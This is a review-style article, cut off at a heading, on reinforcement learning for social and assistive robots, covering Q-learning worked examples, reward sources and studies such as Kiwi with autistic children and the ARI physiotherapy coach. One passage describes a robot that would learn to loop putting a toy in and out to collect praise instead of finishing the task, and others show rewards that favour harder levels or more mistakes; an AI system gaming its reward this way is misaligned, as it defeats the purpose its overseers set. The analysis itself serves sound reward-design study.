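# Reinforcement learning in social and assistive robots: methods, limits and safety

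## Social robots, assistive robots and the basics of reinforcement learning

Social and assistive robots teach, coach, remind, accompany or physically help people. Their users include schoolchildren, hospital patients, older adults in care homes and people with disabilities, and the help they need varies widely. Engineers can write the rules for a robot's behaviour by hand, or they can let the robot learn part of it by trial and error. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the main family of methods for this kind of learning. The robot tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total score over time.

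### The robots and the people who use them

Authors define social robots differently. In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) drew on six definitions and kept two features: a physical body, and the ability to interact and communicate with people. This excludes phone chatbots, which have no physical body, and welding arms, which don't interact with people. A typical social robot is Pepper, a humanoid that one research team trained to help visitors to a shopping mall. It greeted them, chatted, gave directions to shops and told them about discounts.

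*Defining Socially Assistive Robotics* (Feil-Seifer and Matarić, 2005) named the field and described it as the overlap between assistive robotics and robots built for social interaction. A socially assistive robot helps through talk, gesture and encouragement, without physical contact, and its designers aim for measurable progress in recovery, rehabilitation or learning. A companion robot that people just enjoy talking to would not qualify. Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025) built a socially assistive physiotherapy coach on ARI, a humanoid 165 cm tall, and describe it in *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*. The robot leads a patient through shoulder exercises for up to 20 minutes, demonstrates the movements with its own arms, and decides how many repetitions to ask for.

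Physically assistive robots help by touching or moving a person or their belongings. They include robots that feed or dress people, help them move about, or pick up and carry objects for them (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, *Physically Assistive Robots*, 2023). *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a robot with a moving base and an arm that helps people with disabilities to eat. Its developers began work in 2014 and for years tested it with only one person with disabilities, who had also helped to develop it. They then ran a study with eight people with disabilities who had not helped to develop it.

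Physically and socially assistive robots serve rather different people. Nanavati and colleagues report that research on physical assistance concentrates on people with motor impairments, people who are blind or have low vision, and older adults, while research on social assistance concentrates on people with autism, people with dementia and, again, older adults. Feil-Seifer and Matarić add convalescing stroke and heart patients, and students. Many of these people are vulnerable users, meaning that their age, illness, disability or dependence makes it harder for them to notice, resist or recover from a robot's mistakes. They are also often missing from the experiments. Half of the 87 user studies of physically assistive robots that Nanavati and colleagues reviewed included no participant with a disability.

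Feil-Seifer and Matarić listed lower physical risk as an advantage of robots that never touch anyone. This holds for collisions, but a robot coach can still injure a patient by asking for too many repetitions. Bettosi and colleagues designed their robot's reward with that kind of injury in mind.

### A coaching robot as a learning problem

A much simpler coach than ARI might choose between an easy and a hard exercise each time. It would have to learn when to choose each.

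The state is what the robot registers about the situation, here either "fresh" or "tired". The action is the robot's choice of exercise, "easy" or "hard". The reward is a number that scores the result, for example 1 point if the patient completes an easy exercise, 3 points for a hard one, and 0 if the patient gives up. A policy is a rule that links states to actions, such as "hard when fresh, easy when tired". An episode is one complete run of the task, in this case one exercise session. The states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, make up a Markov decision process.

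The robot's objective is the total reward still to come, which RL researchers call the return. Usually they discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and a patient completes a hard exercise, gives up on a second hard one and then completes an easy one, the return is 3 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 3.81. If the robot had followed the first hard exercise with two easy ones and the patient had completed both, the return would have been 3 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 4.71. With γ = 0, the robot would consider only the next exercise.

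The robot starts without knowing any of this. It has to ask a tired patient to do a hard exercise at least once to learn how it affects them. Trying actions that do not currently look best, in order to learn their effects, is called exploration. It requires effort from a patient here, unlike in a video game, where it uses only computing time. The most common method is the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the robot takes the action that looks best most of the time and picks one at random with a small probability ε. Designers often lower ε as the robot learns.

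The real physiotherapy coach has the same parts on a larger scale. Its state combines the number of the current set (1 to 18), the patient's tolerance for exertion (low, average or high) and a running average of recent performance in twelve bands, which makes 648 possible states. Its actions raise or lower the planned number of repetitions by up to 70%. Bettosi and colleagues built the reward from two terms. The first, weighted 0.8, is the square of the repetitions the patient achieved divided by the number the patient was capable of that day. The second, weighted 0.2, is highest when the patient rates the effort at 3 ("moderate") on a ten-point scale, and falls as the rating moves away from 3. They explain that without the second term, the robot would learn to push patients at the risk of injuring them.

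### Q-learning, with numbers

Q-learning is the method that Akalin and Loutfi found most often in social robotics. The robot keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run reward of each action in each state. After every action it corrects one of these estimates:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α × (R + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A))

S is the state the robot was in, A the action it took, R the reward it received and S′ the state that followed. The term max Q(S′, a) is the highest estimate among the actions available in S′. The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

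Suppose that after some sessions the coaching robot holds these estimates:

| Patient's state | Easy exercise | Hard exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Tired | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The patient is fresh. An easy exercise has the highest value in the table, but the robot explores and picks a hard one. The patient completes it, which earns 3 points, and is now tired. The best estimate for a tired patient is 2.0, so with γ = 0.9 the robot calculates a value of 3 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 4.8 for the hard exercise. The old estimate was 4.0. With α = 0.1 the robot adds a tenth of the 0.8 difference, and the new estimate is 4.08.

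If the patient had given up instead, the reward would have been 0 and the same sum would have given 1.8. The estimate would then have dropped from 4.0 to 3.78, so one failure lowers the estimate by more than two successes raise it.

The example also shows how slowly the robot learns, even with only two states and two actions. If every hard exercise succeeds and the other estimates do not change, the estimate for "hard" with a fresh patient will exceed the one for "easy" after ten successes. With ε at 0.1, the robot tries the less favoured action about once in twenty choices, so it would need about 200 choices with a fresh patient before it favoured "hard". A higher α would speed this up, but the estimates would change more after each good or bad day.

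SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum with the estimate for the action the robot actually takes next. If the robot explored again and gave the tired patient another hard exercise, SARSA would use 0.5 where Q-learning uses 2.0, and the estimate would fall slightly, to 3.945. Because Q-learning's update does not depend on what the robot does next, it can also learn from data that an older policy or another robot produced.

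### Bandits and deep reinforcement learning

A bandit is the simplest form of RL. An action affects the reward but not the next state, so the robot doesn't need to estimate future rewards and the update becomes Q(A) ← Q(A) + α × (R − Q(A)). This suits one-off choices. For example, Akalin and Loutfi describe a robot that gave people scripted spoken advice about drinks, with a reward calculated from the calories and quantity of the drink each person then chose. A bandit is a riskier simplification for the exercise coach. If a hard exercise at the start leaves the patient too tired to finish the session, the bandit still credits that exercise with its 3 points and ignores its effect on the rest of the session.

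Deep RL handles the opposite problem, too many states. A table works for two states, or for 648, but there are more possible camera images than any table could list. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, which estimates the values of new situations from their similarity to those in its training data. Akalin and Loutfi's main example is a Pepper robot that learned to greet passers-by directly from camera images. It could wait, look towards the person, wave, or offer a handshake. A touch sensor on its hand supplied the reward, 1 for a successful handshake and −0.1 for a failed one. The robot gathered experience in sessions with people and trained afterwards, so nobody had to wait while the network updated. Other deep methods adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions from value estimates. Bettosi and colleagues used one such method, proximal policy optimization (PPO),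 which keeps each change to the policy small.

Deep RL has done very well in other areas of robotics. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) cite champion-level drone racing and walking controllers in commercial four-legged robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. They found limited success in human-robot interaction, especially when the robot and person have to collaborate physically.

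### Where the reward comes from

Akalin and Loutfi's 2021 survey is the best overview of the field at that time. It included only studies with a physical robot and real human input, which excluded a large literature on simulated agents. Most robots in these studies chose among a handful of actions and learned a single task. Safety limits on learning received little attention, because most experiments took place in laboratories where researchers could step in. The survey predates the use of large language models in robots. In *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (2026), Huang, Doğan and Gunes described such models as one of two standard ways to personalise a social robot, alongside RL from users' immediate reactions.

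Akalin and Loutfi sort the studies by the source of the reward, and this is the most useful part of the survey. Their summary tables have 24 entries for human feedback, 16 for task performance and 6 for the robot's internal drives.

Learning from human feedback is also called interactive RL. The feedback is explicit when a person gives it deliberately, through a button, a screen or the robot's touch sensors. In one experiment, people stroked a Sony AIBO robot dog to reward it and tapped it to punish it. The feedback is implicit when the robot infers the reward from a person's natural behaviour. A joke-telling robot called Reeti learned its audience's taste from laughs and smiles, and Tega, a language-learning companion for young children, combined a child's facial engagement with a score for the child's learning. The distinction is not always clear. The survey classifies the feedback to a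 comic robot whose listeners told it "very funny" or "not funny" as implicit, although a spoken rating seems about as deliberate as a button press.

Akalin and Loutfi call explicit feedback noiseless, but this seems overstated. They also report that human teachers give feedback less often as they get bored or tired, and that teachers give more praise than punishment.

Task-performance rewards measure how well the job gets done. Some measure the user's success, as with a mobile robot that adjusted its distance, speed and speech to raise the number of exercises a person completed. Others measure the robot's own success, as with a robot bartender that earned 350 points for completing a customer's order and lost points for leaving customers waiting or turning away from one who was still talking. Some designs measure both. The physiotherapy coach combines two families of reward, counting repetitions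 as task performance and the patient's answer to "How did you find that exercise?" as human feedback.

The third family takes its model from biology. The robot has artificial "drives", such as a need for company or for energy, and each drive grows until some action satisfies it. Designers combine the drives into a single figure for the robot's "well-being":

Wb = Wb(ideal) − Σ αᵢDᵢ

Dᵢ is the current strength of drive i, with zero meaning no need, and αᵢ is the weight given to that drive, unrelated to the learning rate. The reward is the change in well-being, Wb, from one step to the next. For example, if the ideal value is 100, the drive for company is 20 with weight 1, and the drive for energy is 10 with weight 0.5, well-being is 75. If a conversation lowers the drive for company to 5, well-being rises to 90 and the robot receives a reward of 15. Maggie, a robot in a laboratory with a music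 player, a docking station and human visitors, used this kind of reward to learn what to do with each of them. Such a reward gives the robot a reason to act when nobody is giving feedback. But the formula measures the robot's well-being, so the user benefits only if the designer has chosen drives that also serve the user.

### Why people are hard to learn from

Every method above assumes that the state contains what the robot needs to predict what happens next. Human behaviour often violates this assumption. Tang and colleagues note that human behaviour depends on history that the state leaves out, that it is only partly rational, and that data about it are expensive to collect. In the running example, "tired" covers both a patient who has just done thirty repetitions and one who slept badly, and the two may respond differently to a hard exercise.

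The physiotherapy project illustrates how much people vary. Bettosi and colleagues asked 33 people, nearly all of them practising therapists, to play patients in exercise sessions with the robot. In 15 of the 63 sessions, the therapist played a patient whom the robot was working too hard. The strongest group in those sessions still managed 87% of the repetitions the robot asked for, while the weakest managed 18%. Because therapists were acting as patients, the exact figures may not hold for real patients, but a policy that suits one end of that range could injure someone at the other. The same person's performance also varies, and the team identified six daily patterns, including a good day, a slow decline and a sudden collapse halfway through.

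ARI cannot sense effort or pain directly, so it asks the user, and a language model converts the answer into a score on the ten-point scale. That score matched an experienced physiotherapist's exactly in 48% of cases and was within one point in 94%. Because the reward peaks at a score of 3, an error of one point is noticeable.

Learning from people is also slow. A simulated patient can run through thousands of sessions while a real one does a single set of exercises. A person's reaction may come seconds after the action that caused it, when the robot has already moved on to something else. Akalin and Loutfi describe one group that modelled human response times statistically to credit the right action. Long sessions tire and bore people, so they give the robot less feedback. In exercise coaching, fatigue also changes what the robot is trying to learn.

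Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that people adapt to the robot while it adapts to them, so the robot's estimates of a person go out of date. They looked for studies that measured effects on both the robot and the person, and found 20 among 199 records. Ten of these were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. The larger studies drew their participants from outside the groups the robots were meant for.

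### Four views of where behaviour should come from

Researchers have responded to these difficulties in four ways.

Some researchers want the robot to learn while it works with its user. In *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism*, Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) placed a robot tutor in the homes of 17 autistic children for a month each and let it adjust its teaching to each child. Others want a human supervisor to teach the robot. *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy* describes a therapy robot that asks a supervisor whether an action is suitable before it acts, then learns from the answer. Bettosi and colleagues trained the robot before it met any patient, using a user simulator, a computer model of how a person responds. Others think the robot can do without trial and error, because its behaviour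 can be adapted well enough by expert-written rules or by a language model given the user's details and history, as Huang and colleagues describe.

The disagreement is about how much interaction a robot needs in order to learn, whether its learning leaves users better off, whether a numerical reward can represent what is good for a person, and whether a robot can explore, or touch someone, without doing harm. It is also about how much of what the robot is doing a small child or a person with dementia can understand, refuse or recover from.

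## The case for learning with the user

Therapists get to know a patient over several sessions and become better at reading that patient's cues. Tapus, Ţăpuş and Matarić made this comparison in *User–robot personality matching and assistive robot behavior adaptation for post-stroke rehabilitation therapy* (2008) to explain why their exercise robot might need several sessions to suit a new patient. Researchers who share their view want the robot to keep learning from its user's reactions and results after the two have met.

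### Why rules and experts may not be enough

People differ in ways that a designer cannot easily predict. *Adaptive Linguistic Style for an Assistive Robotic Health Companion* (Ritschel, Seiderer and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of a talking robot with older people in an everyday setting. The robot gave reminders, information and health advice, and the participants disagreed about how politely it should phrase them. People also change, as when a child outgrows easy counting games or a stroke patient regains strength.

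Akalin and Loutfi argue that keeping up with such changes through hand-written rules takes a lot of labour. Rules for complex interactions may be hard to write at all, partly because people cannot always explain their own behaviour. With RL, the designer specifies only the goal, and the robot can learn a separate policy for each user. In *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots*, Thomaz and Cakmak argue more broadly that nobody can program a service robot in advance with every skill it will need, so it has to be able to learn from ordinary people once it is in use.

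Clabaugh and colleagues concluded that having experts adjust each robot by hand was infeasible for autistic children, whose needs vary especially widely, because there are too many children and real homes are too unpredictable. Personalised therapy already takes more time and money than many families have, and a robot that needed a specialist to tune it would have the same problem.

Learning from one person is most practical when the task is narrow and the meetings are frequent. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) gives the examples of teaching, therapy and assistance, where the robot sees the same person repeatedly and only has to track a few things about them, such as their progress or response to treatment.

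Most of this supports adaptation in general. A tutor that moves a child up a level after three correct answers also adapts, but it follows a rule someone wrote in advance. The case for RL in particular depends on the stronger claim that designers often do not know which change will help a given person, so the robot has to try some changes and see which ones help.

### Early experiments

In one of the simplest early experiments, Barraquand and Crowley used caresses and taps to teach an AIBO robot dog that had two actions, barking and playing. According to Akalin and Loutfi, the main difficulty was that people gradually stopped giving feedback. Ordinary Q-learning treats missing feedback as a reward of zero, so each repetition without feedback lowers the estimated value of an action the robot has already learned well.

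Barraquand and Crowley responded by giving each combination of state and action its own learning rate, which fell as the situation became familiar and was much smaller when no feedback came. The dog then learned faster and forgot more slowly. To handle late feedback, they credited a caress to a longer stretch of earlier behaviour than a tap. Learning improved further when the dog applied what it had learned to similar situations.

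Other researchers tried to do without deliberate feedback. When two people talk, they adjust their distance and eye contact mostly without thinking, to avoid discomfort. *Robot Behavior Adaptation for Human-Robot Interaction based on Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues, 2005) describes a humanoid robot, Robovie, with a similar ability. Robovie used small body signals as signs of a person's comfort or discomfort, and adjusted its distance, how much it met the person's gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements. The team reported that it adapted to individual preferences in an experiment with twelve people. This feedback requires no effort from the user, but the robot can misread it, because people also shift about for other reasons, such as boredom or sore feet.

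Tapus and colleagues used the user's performance as the reward. Their robot was a wheeled base with a laser rangefinder, a camera and speakers, and it had no physical contact with users. It encouraged people to do exercises common in stroke rehabilitation, such as moving pencils from one bin to another, and tracked their arm movements with a motion sensor.

The study began with 19 volunteers, a personality questionnaire and two fixed versions of the robot. One version offered gentle praise in a low, quiet voice and the other challenged people in a higher, louder one. Extroverts stayed with the challenging robot for 8.1 minutes on average and with the gentle one for 5.2. Introverts stayed with the gentle robot for 7.4 minutes and with the challenging one for 6.1. These times are not entirely reliable, because the speech recogniser sometimes mistook breathing or background noise for "stop"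 and ended the session.

### Policy-gradient adjustment, step by step

The learning version of the exercise robot started from the questionnaire. It had one set of options for extroverts and another for introverts, and it had to find what suited the person within that set. Four therapy styles, three distances and three speeds gave 36 combinations. For extroverts, the styles ranged from a coach who shouted "Move! Move!" to milder encouragement, and for introverts, from "supportive" to "nurturing".

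Tapus and colleagues used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the robot's settings directly. They chose it over Q-learning because they saw no obvious way to define the states. The policy is just three numbers, for style, distance and speed. The robot varies these numbers slightly, measures how the reward changes, and then shifts them in the direction that seems to increase it.

The reward was the number of exercises the person had completed in the previous 15 seconds, averaged over a minute. The robot kept its settings as long as the reward stayed at 7 or above. If it dropped lower, the robot created five variants of its settings by randomly raising, lowering or keeping each number, and tried each for a minute.

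Suppose an introverted user's robot currently uses style 2, stays 1.7 m away and moves at 0.15 m/s. A round of experiments might produce these invented results:

| Minute | Style | Distance | Speed | Exercises per 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.7 m | 0.15 m/s | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 m | 0.15 m/s | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.2 m | 0.20 m/s | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.2 m | 0.10 m/s | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 m | 0.20 m/s | 5 |

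The robot now considers one setting at a time. Style 3 averaged 7.5 exercises, style 2 averaged 6.5 and style 1 scored 5, so the robot switches to style 3. A distance of 1.2 m averaged 7.5, against 6.5 at 1.7 m and 5 at 2.2 m, so it moves closer. The current speed averaged 8, better than either alternative, so the robot keeps it. The new settings are style 3, 1.2 m and 0.15 m/s, a combination it has never tried.

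This method learns about three settings from only five trials, but it is easily misled. If the user is tired by the fifth minute, the robot wrongly attributes the slowdown to the higher speed. Tapus and colleagues knew that fatigue would slow people down whatever the robot did, and they lowered the threshold from 7 to 6 after ten minutes. That makes the robot slower to start experimenting, but it does not correct for fatigue when comparing an early minute with a late one.

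The method can also settle on settings that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. Each round takes five minutes, so a 15-minute session allows three at most.

Twelve healthy volunteers aged 19 to 35 tried the adaptive robot, using their weaker hand. For eleven of them, the robot spent the most time in the therapy style they later named as their favourite. For the twelfth, it started with the style furthest from that person's preference and reached the preferred style only at the end. The robot matched people's preferred distance less often than their preferred style, and their preferred speed least often. Many participants could not tell the three speeds apart. In a further experiment, the robot also varied the accent and gender of its voice, and the team suspected that switching between a man's and a woman's voice had distracted people from everything else.

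Tapus and colleagues concluded that adaptation can improve people's performance. But their adaptation experiments compared the robot's settings with people's stated preferences, and no group used a robot with fixed settings. The robot could often find a preferred style within 15 minutes, but the results do not show that this led anyone to do more exercises, or that the method works for stroke patients. The team planned a longer study with patients, which would have given the robot many more trials.

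### A month at home with Kiwi

Matarić's laboratory at the University of Southern California later tested long-term learning with autistic children. Clabaugh and colleagues built Kiwi, a tabletop robot with an animated face, and left one with each of 17 children aged 3 to 7 who had mild to moderate diagnoses. Each robot stayed for at least 30 days, with an average of 41, and the families could switch it on and off as they liked.

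Kiwi introduced itself as a space explorer who needed help to get home. The child helped by playing games on a touchscreen, such as dragging the right number of moon rocks into a box. The ten types of game, most of them about early mathematics, each had five levels of difficulty. Kiwi worked without an operator. Separate controllers handled different parts of its behaviour, including what it said about itself and what it asked the child about their day. Two of these controllers learned from the child by Q-learning, one to choose the level of challenge and the other to choose how much help to give after a mistake.

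For the level of challenge, the state was the current game and the action was one of the five levels, which gives 10 × 5 = 50 state-action pairs. The reward was:

R = c, if the child made no more than five mistakes

R = −c, if the child made more

Here c is the level. The robot gains 4 points when a child finishes a level 4 game with three mistakes and loses 4 points when a child makes six.

At any given level, the formula gives the same reward for a perfect game and a game with five mistakes. It also favours harder levels quite strongly. Suppose a child stays within the limit 80% of the time at level 3 and 70% of the time at level 5. The average reward is 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.8 at level 3, and 5 × 0.7 − 5 × 0.3 = 2.0 at level 5. The robot would settle on level 5, even though the child fails more often there.

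Kiwi picked the next game at random, regardless of the level it had just chosen, so it was in effect solving ten small bandit problems, one for each game. Its state did not include what the child had learned the day before, so it could detect progress only through changes in the rewards.

For help, the robot chose between four kinds of hint. The mildest restated the goal, and the strongest told the child exactly how many more objects to add. (A fifth option, moving on to something else, followed automatically after too many mistakes.) This gives 10 × 4 = 40 pairs. The reward was:

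R = B − f / (m + h + 1)

The hint level is f, the number of mistakes is m and the number of help requests is h. B is 5 if the child stayed within five mistakes and 0 otherwise. After one mistake and no help requests, the robot earns 5 − 1/2 = 4.5 points for the mildest hint and 5 − 4/2 = 3 for the strongest. The robot therefore learns to give as little help as it can while keeping the child within five mistakes.

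Clabaugh and colleagues did not want to penalise requests for help too heavily, which may be why they divided by this sum. An odd side effect is that the reward rises with the number of mistakes, up to the limit. With the strongest hint, a child who makes five mistakes earns the robot 5 − 4/6 = 4.33 points, while a child who makes one earns it only 3.

The level of help settled after 25 to 50 mistakes and help requests, but the level of challenge took more than 100 games to begin to settle. Children played about 13 games a session on average, so this took around ten sessions, and the average child completed only 14. For most of the study, the robot was therefore still adjusting the challenge for a typical child. Two children played too little for the level of challenge to settle at all.

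An educational psychologist tested the children's mathematics near the start and again at the end, using two parts of the Wechsler Individual Achievement Test, a standard test of school skills on which 100 to 110 counts as average. Scores rose by 7.0 points in numerical operations and 7.1 in mathematical reasoning, and all 16 children who took both tests improved. The gains were about half a standard deviation and statistically significant.

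### Whether the adaptation caused the gains

Clabaugh and colleagues presented these gains as a result of personalisation, but their study cannot establish that because it had no control group. Every child was also in full-time education and therapy, which may have produced some of the improvement. The children had seen the test a few weeks earlier, so some may have been more used to it. The researchers had also aligned the games with the test, which is sensible teaching but makes the scores a weaker guide to general mathematical ability.

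The youngest children's scores need particular caution because the test is for people aged 4 and over, and some of the children were 3. The abstract also reports long-term retention of the material, although the final test took place at the end of the robot's stay.

Even if the robot helped, the games may have been enough without the learning algorithm. Clabaugh and colleagues report that all the children they retested improved, whether or not the robot had adapted to them. One child to whom it had not adapted was among the five who improved most on both parts of the test. They suggest that this child started with a low score and so had plenty of room to improve. That is plausible, but it could also explain the gains of other children who started low and to whom the robot did adapt.

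The researchers explained that they left out a control group because autistic children vary so much in the type and severity of their symptoms that studies often compare each child with their own starting point. This is a fair objection to splitting 17 children into two groups, since chance differences between eight children and nine could easily hide an effect of the robot. But each child could have spent two weeks with the adaptive robot and two weeks with one that chose levels at random or by a fixed rule, in random order. This comparison would have been imperfect, because children would carry what they learned in the first two weeks into the next two, but it would have tested the learning algorithm separately from the games. Other researchers have since compared adaptive and non-adaptive robots directly.

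Only seven children had usable video for measuring attention. They were engaged 65% of the time on average, with no overall rise or fall during the month, so the robot's novelty does not seem to have worn off. However, the children who needed easier games were less engaged, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between a child's best level and their engagement. Clabaugh and colleagues think this was because the robot took so long to learn. A child who needed level 1 had to sit through many games at higher levels first.

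The study had only seven children, so other explanations are possible. For example, children who find counting hard may pay less attention to any counting game. But if the researchers are right, exploration was hardest on the children who most needed help, and adaptation could have made their first weeks worse than a cautious fixed rule would have. Starting everyone at level 1 would have spared those children the hard games, though it would have bored the stronger ones for a while.

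### What has followed

Very few similar studies have appeared since. There seems to be little or no work from 2025 and 2026 in which a robot in a home or clinic learned by RL from its own user.

The closest recent example is *What you reward is what you learn* (2026), in which Song, Okafuji and colleagues installed Sota, a 28 cm humanoid, in a Japanese shopping mall. The robot gave directions and chatted for 12 days, over more than 1,400 encounters. They write that long studies with passers-by in ordinary surroundings "remain scarce", and that most bandit experiments with social robots have been run under controlled conditions.

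Sota used a bandit to choose between six ways of speaking, which combined a slow, normal or fast pace with concise or detailed content. Its method, Thompson sampling, keeps a tally of successes and failures for each option. Before each conversation, it uses the tallies to draw a random plausible success rate for each option, then picks the option with the highest draw. An option with 80 successes in 100 tries will nearly always produce a draw close to 0.8. One with a single success in two tries could produce almost any rate, so the robot still tries it from time to time. As the tallies grow, the draws vary less and the robot experiments less.

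Song and colleagues ran the bandit separately with three definitions of success: a rating of at least 6 out of 7, a conversation that ended with thanks or a goodbye, and a conversation of at least two turns. The robot learned different speaking preferences under each. It talked on its own, but for two of the three definitions, researchers had to watch remotely and vote on whether the conversations had succeeded. The team also collected data with randomly chosen speaking styles, but judged it unfair to compare them with the learning data, because most of the random-style data came from holidays and most of the learning data from weekdays.

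A robot can also learn faster in a mall than in a home because it can pool experience from hundreds of people. Sota had 480 conversations under each definition of success to choose between six options, or about 80 per option. Kiwi had 50 state-action pairs to learn from one child, and had tried each two or three times on average when the level of challenge began to settle. But the case for learning with the user depends on adapting to each person, and Sota learned a speaking style for the average visitor.

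Recent work with individual users has mostly had other aims. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025) describes a robot that plays a fellow pupil. The child tells the robot whether each of its answers is right or wrong, and the robot gradually improves by treating this feedback as a reward of +1 or −1. Teaching the robot is meant to help the child learn. However, the robot learns the answers to the exercises, not how to suit the child.

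Huang and colleagues argue that learning from a user's immediate reactions is an inadequate way to personalise a robot. Kiwi illustrates part of the difficulty, because its rewards scored one game at a time while the aim was progress over weeks.

Coaching robots have also moved away from learning with the patient. Bettosi and colleagues cite the exercise robot of Tapus and colleagues as a predecessor, but they trained their own robot in simulation. *HemiBot*, a 2026 system, coaches people who fail to notice things on one side, usually after a stroke. It makes the exercises harder or easier according to rules written in advance. The rules made the correct decision for all 16 people who tried the system, but its developers don't yet know how well the rules work with real patients, whose performance is more variable.

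## The case for learning from a human teacher or supervisor

A robot that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and some are hard to undo when it is interacting with a child or a patient. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues made this argument against ordinary RL in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (2019). If a robot behaves badly and someone loses trust in it, the interaction may break down for good. They did not think simulation could solve the problem, because simulators fail to capture how complex and unpredictable people are.

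The aim of learning from a human teacher is a robot that behaves acceptably from the first minute, learns quickly, and can be taught by someone with no technical training. A teacher or therapist already knows roughly what to do, so a robot that learns from them can skip much of the trial and error. A good teacher would probably have found a suitable level of challenge for a child in one or two sessions, while the robot Kiwi needed about ten.

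Someone also has to answer for what the robot does, and it is fairly clear who is responsible if a therapist sees each action beforehand and can stop it. *LEADOR* (2021), which sets out a method for designing social robots together with professionals, argues that experts should teach the robot live, in the place where it will work. Teaching this way lets them find out what the robot can do and where it fails, which they can't do if they only supply recordings for engineers to process later.

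### Ways to teach a robot

Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, list four main kinds of teaching signal: demonstration, correction, evaluation (which includes reward) and ranking. Other researchers have added guidance before an action and the right to approve or veto it. A therapist could use any of these with the exercise coach:

| Method | What the therapist does | Main drawback |
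|---|---|---|
| Reward | Presses "good" or "bad" after an exercise | Gives no hint of what would have been better |
| Guidance | Tells the robot beforehand to consider only easy exercises | Has to come before the robot chooses |
| Correction | Replaces a hard exercise with an easy one | The therapist has to spot the error and know the remedy |
| Demonstration | Chooses every exercise while the robot records the choices | Covers only the situations that came up |
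| Approval or veto | Confirms or cancels each exercise the robot proposes | Needs constant attention |
| Ranking | Puts three exercise plans in order | All three may be bad |

The methods differ in how much the robot learns from each input. If there are ten possible exercises, "bad" rules out one, while a correction identifies the right one. Spoken language can combine several of these methods, as in "that was too hard, so try an easy one whenever she slows down".

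Demonstrations can also replace the hand-written reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot estimates a reward function that would explain the expert's choices. Andriella (2022), in *Introducing CARESSER*, points out that the expert might have to keep giving demonstrations as circumstances change.

People can also help a robot learn without teaching it. For example, a robot can use people's smiles as a reward, and therapists played patients to help ARI learn.

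### How people actually teach

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) questioned whether the feedback in interactive RL behaves like an ordinary reward, and studied how people taught a simulated robot. People rewarded the robot for what it had just done, but also to encourage what they hoped it would do next. A standard algorithm would credit that encouragement to the wrong action.

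Negative feedback from a human teacher is ambiguous. Akalin and Loutfi describe experiments in which Thomaz and Breazeal had people teach a virtual agent to bake a cake. A negative reward could mean both that the last action was bad and that the agent should correct it. The agent learned with fewer failures and attempts when it responded to negative rewards by reversing its last action where it could. The physical robot in this research, Leonardo, responded to criticism by waiting for the teacher to refine the example through speech and gesture.

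Teachers' tendency to praise more than punish can mislead a robot that maximises total reward. Suppose a robot has to put three toys in a box, and the teacher gives it 1 point for each toy it puts in and says nothing when it takes one out. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing the task is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Endlessly putting one toy in and taking it out is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26, so the robot would learn never to finish. If the teacher also took away a point each time a toy came out, the loop would be worth only 0.53.

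*Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework in which the learner builds a model of how a person rewards actions. It then picks the action it predicts the person will rate highest now. Because it does not add up future praise, it has no incentive to repeat a loop of actions to collect more. The teacher has to consider long-term effects instead, which is reasonable to expect of a therapist judging exercises but less so of a beginner.

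Learning also slows when people give less feedback over time, as they did with the AIBO robot dog. Akalin and Loutfi describe a study by Suay and colleagues in which 31 people taught a Nao, a small humanoid, to catch robotic toys using one of three methods. Interactive RL took longer because people stopped giving rewards or changed how they gave them. People got better results with Confidence-Based Autonomy, in which the robot asks for a demonstration when it is unsure. Unlike experts, inexperienced users could not teach the task by interactive RL in the time allowed.

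### How guidance reduces the search

Suay and Chernova tested guidance on a Nao robot that had to sort objects. They ran four experiments, pairing a small or large number of possible states with either reward alone or reward plus guidance. Guidance considerably reduced the learning time and the number of states the robot explored, and it helped more when there were more possible states.

A teacher can reduce the number of action sequences a robot has to choose from. A robot with six possible actions at each of three steps has 6³ = 216 possible sequences. If the teacher narrows each choice to two actions, only 8 remain, or one in 27. With five steps, the same guidance cuts 7,776 sequences to 32, or one in 243. Q-learning doesn't try every sequence, but it visits many states that a person could tell it to ignore.

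The robot Leonardo also benefited when nine people helped it learn to operate a puzzle box. Thomaz and Cakmak report that it reached one of the intended goals after an average of 3.56 actions with a teacher and 11.2 alone. With teachers, it also learned more general ways to open the lid. But it acquired a wider range of skills when it explored alone, and none of the teachers concentrated on the hardest goal, making the box play a song. In a separate experiment with the robot Junior, 29% of teachers never noticed that it could tip some objects over, so they gave it no examples of tipping.

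### SPARC: the robot proposes and the teacher decides

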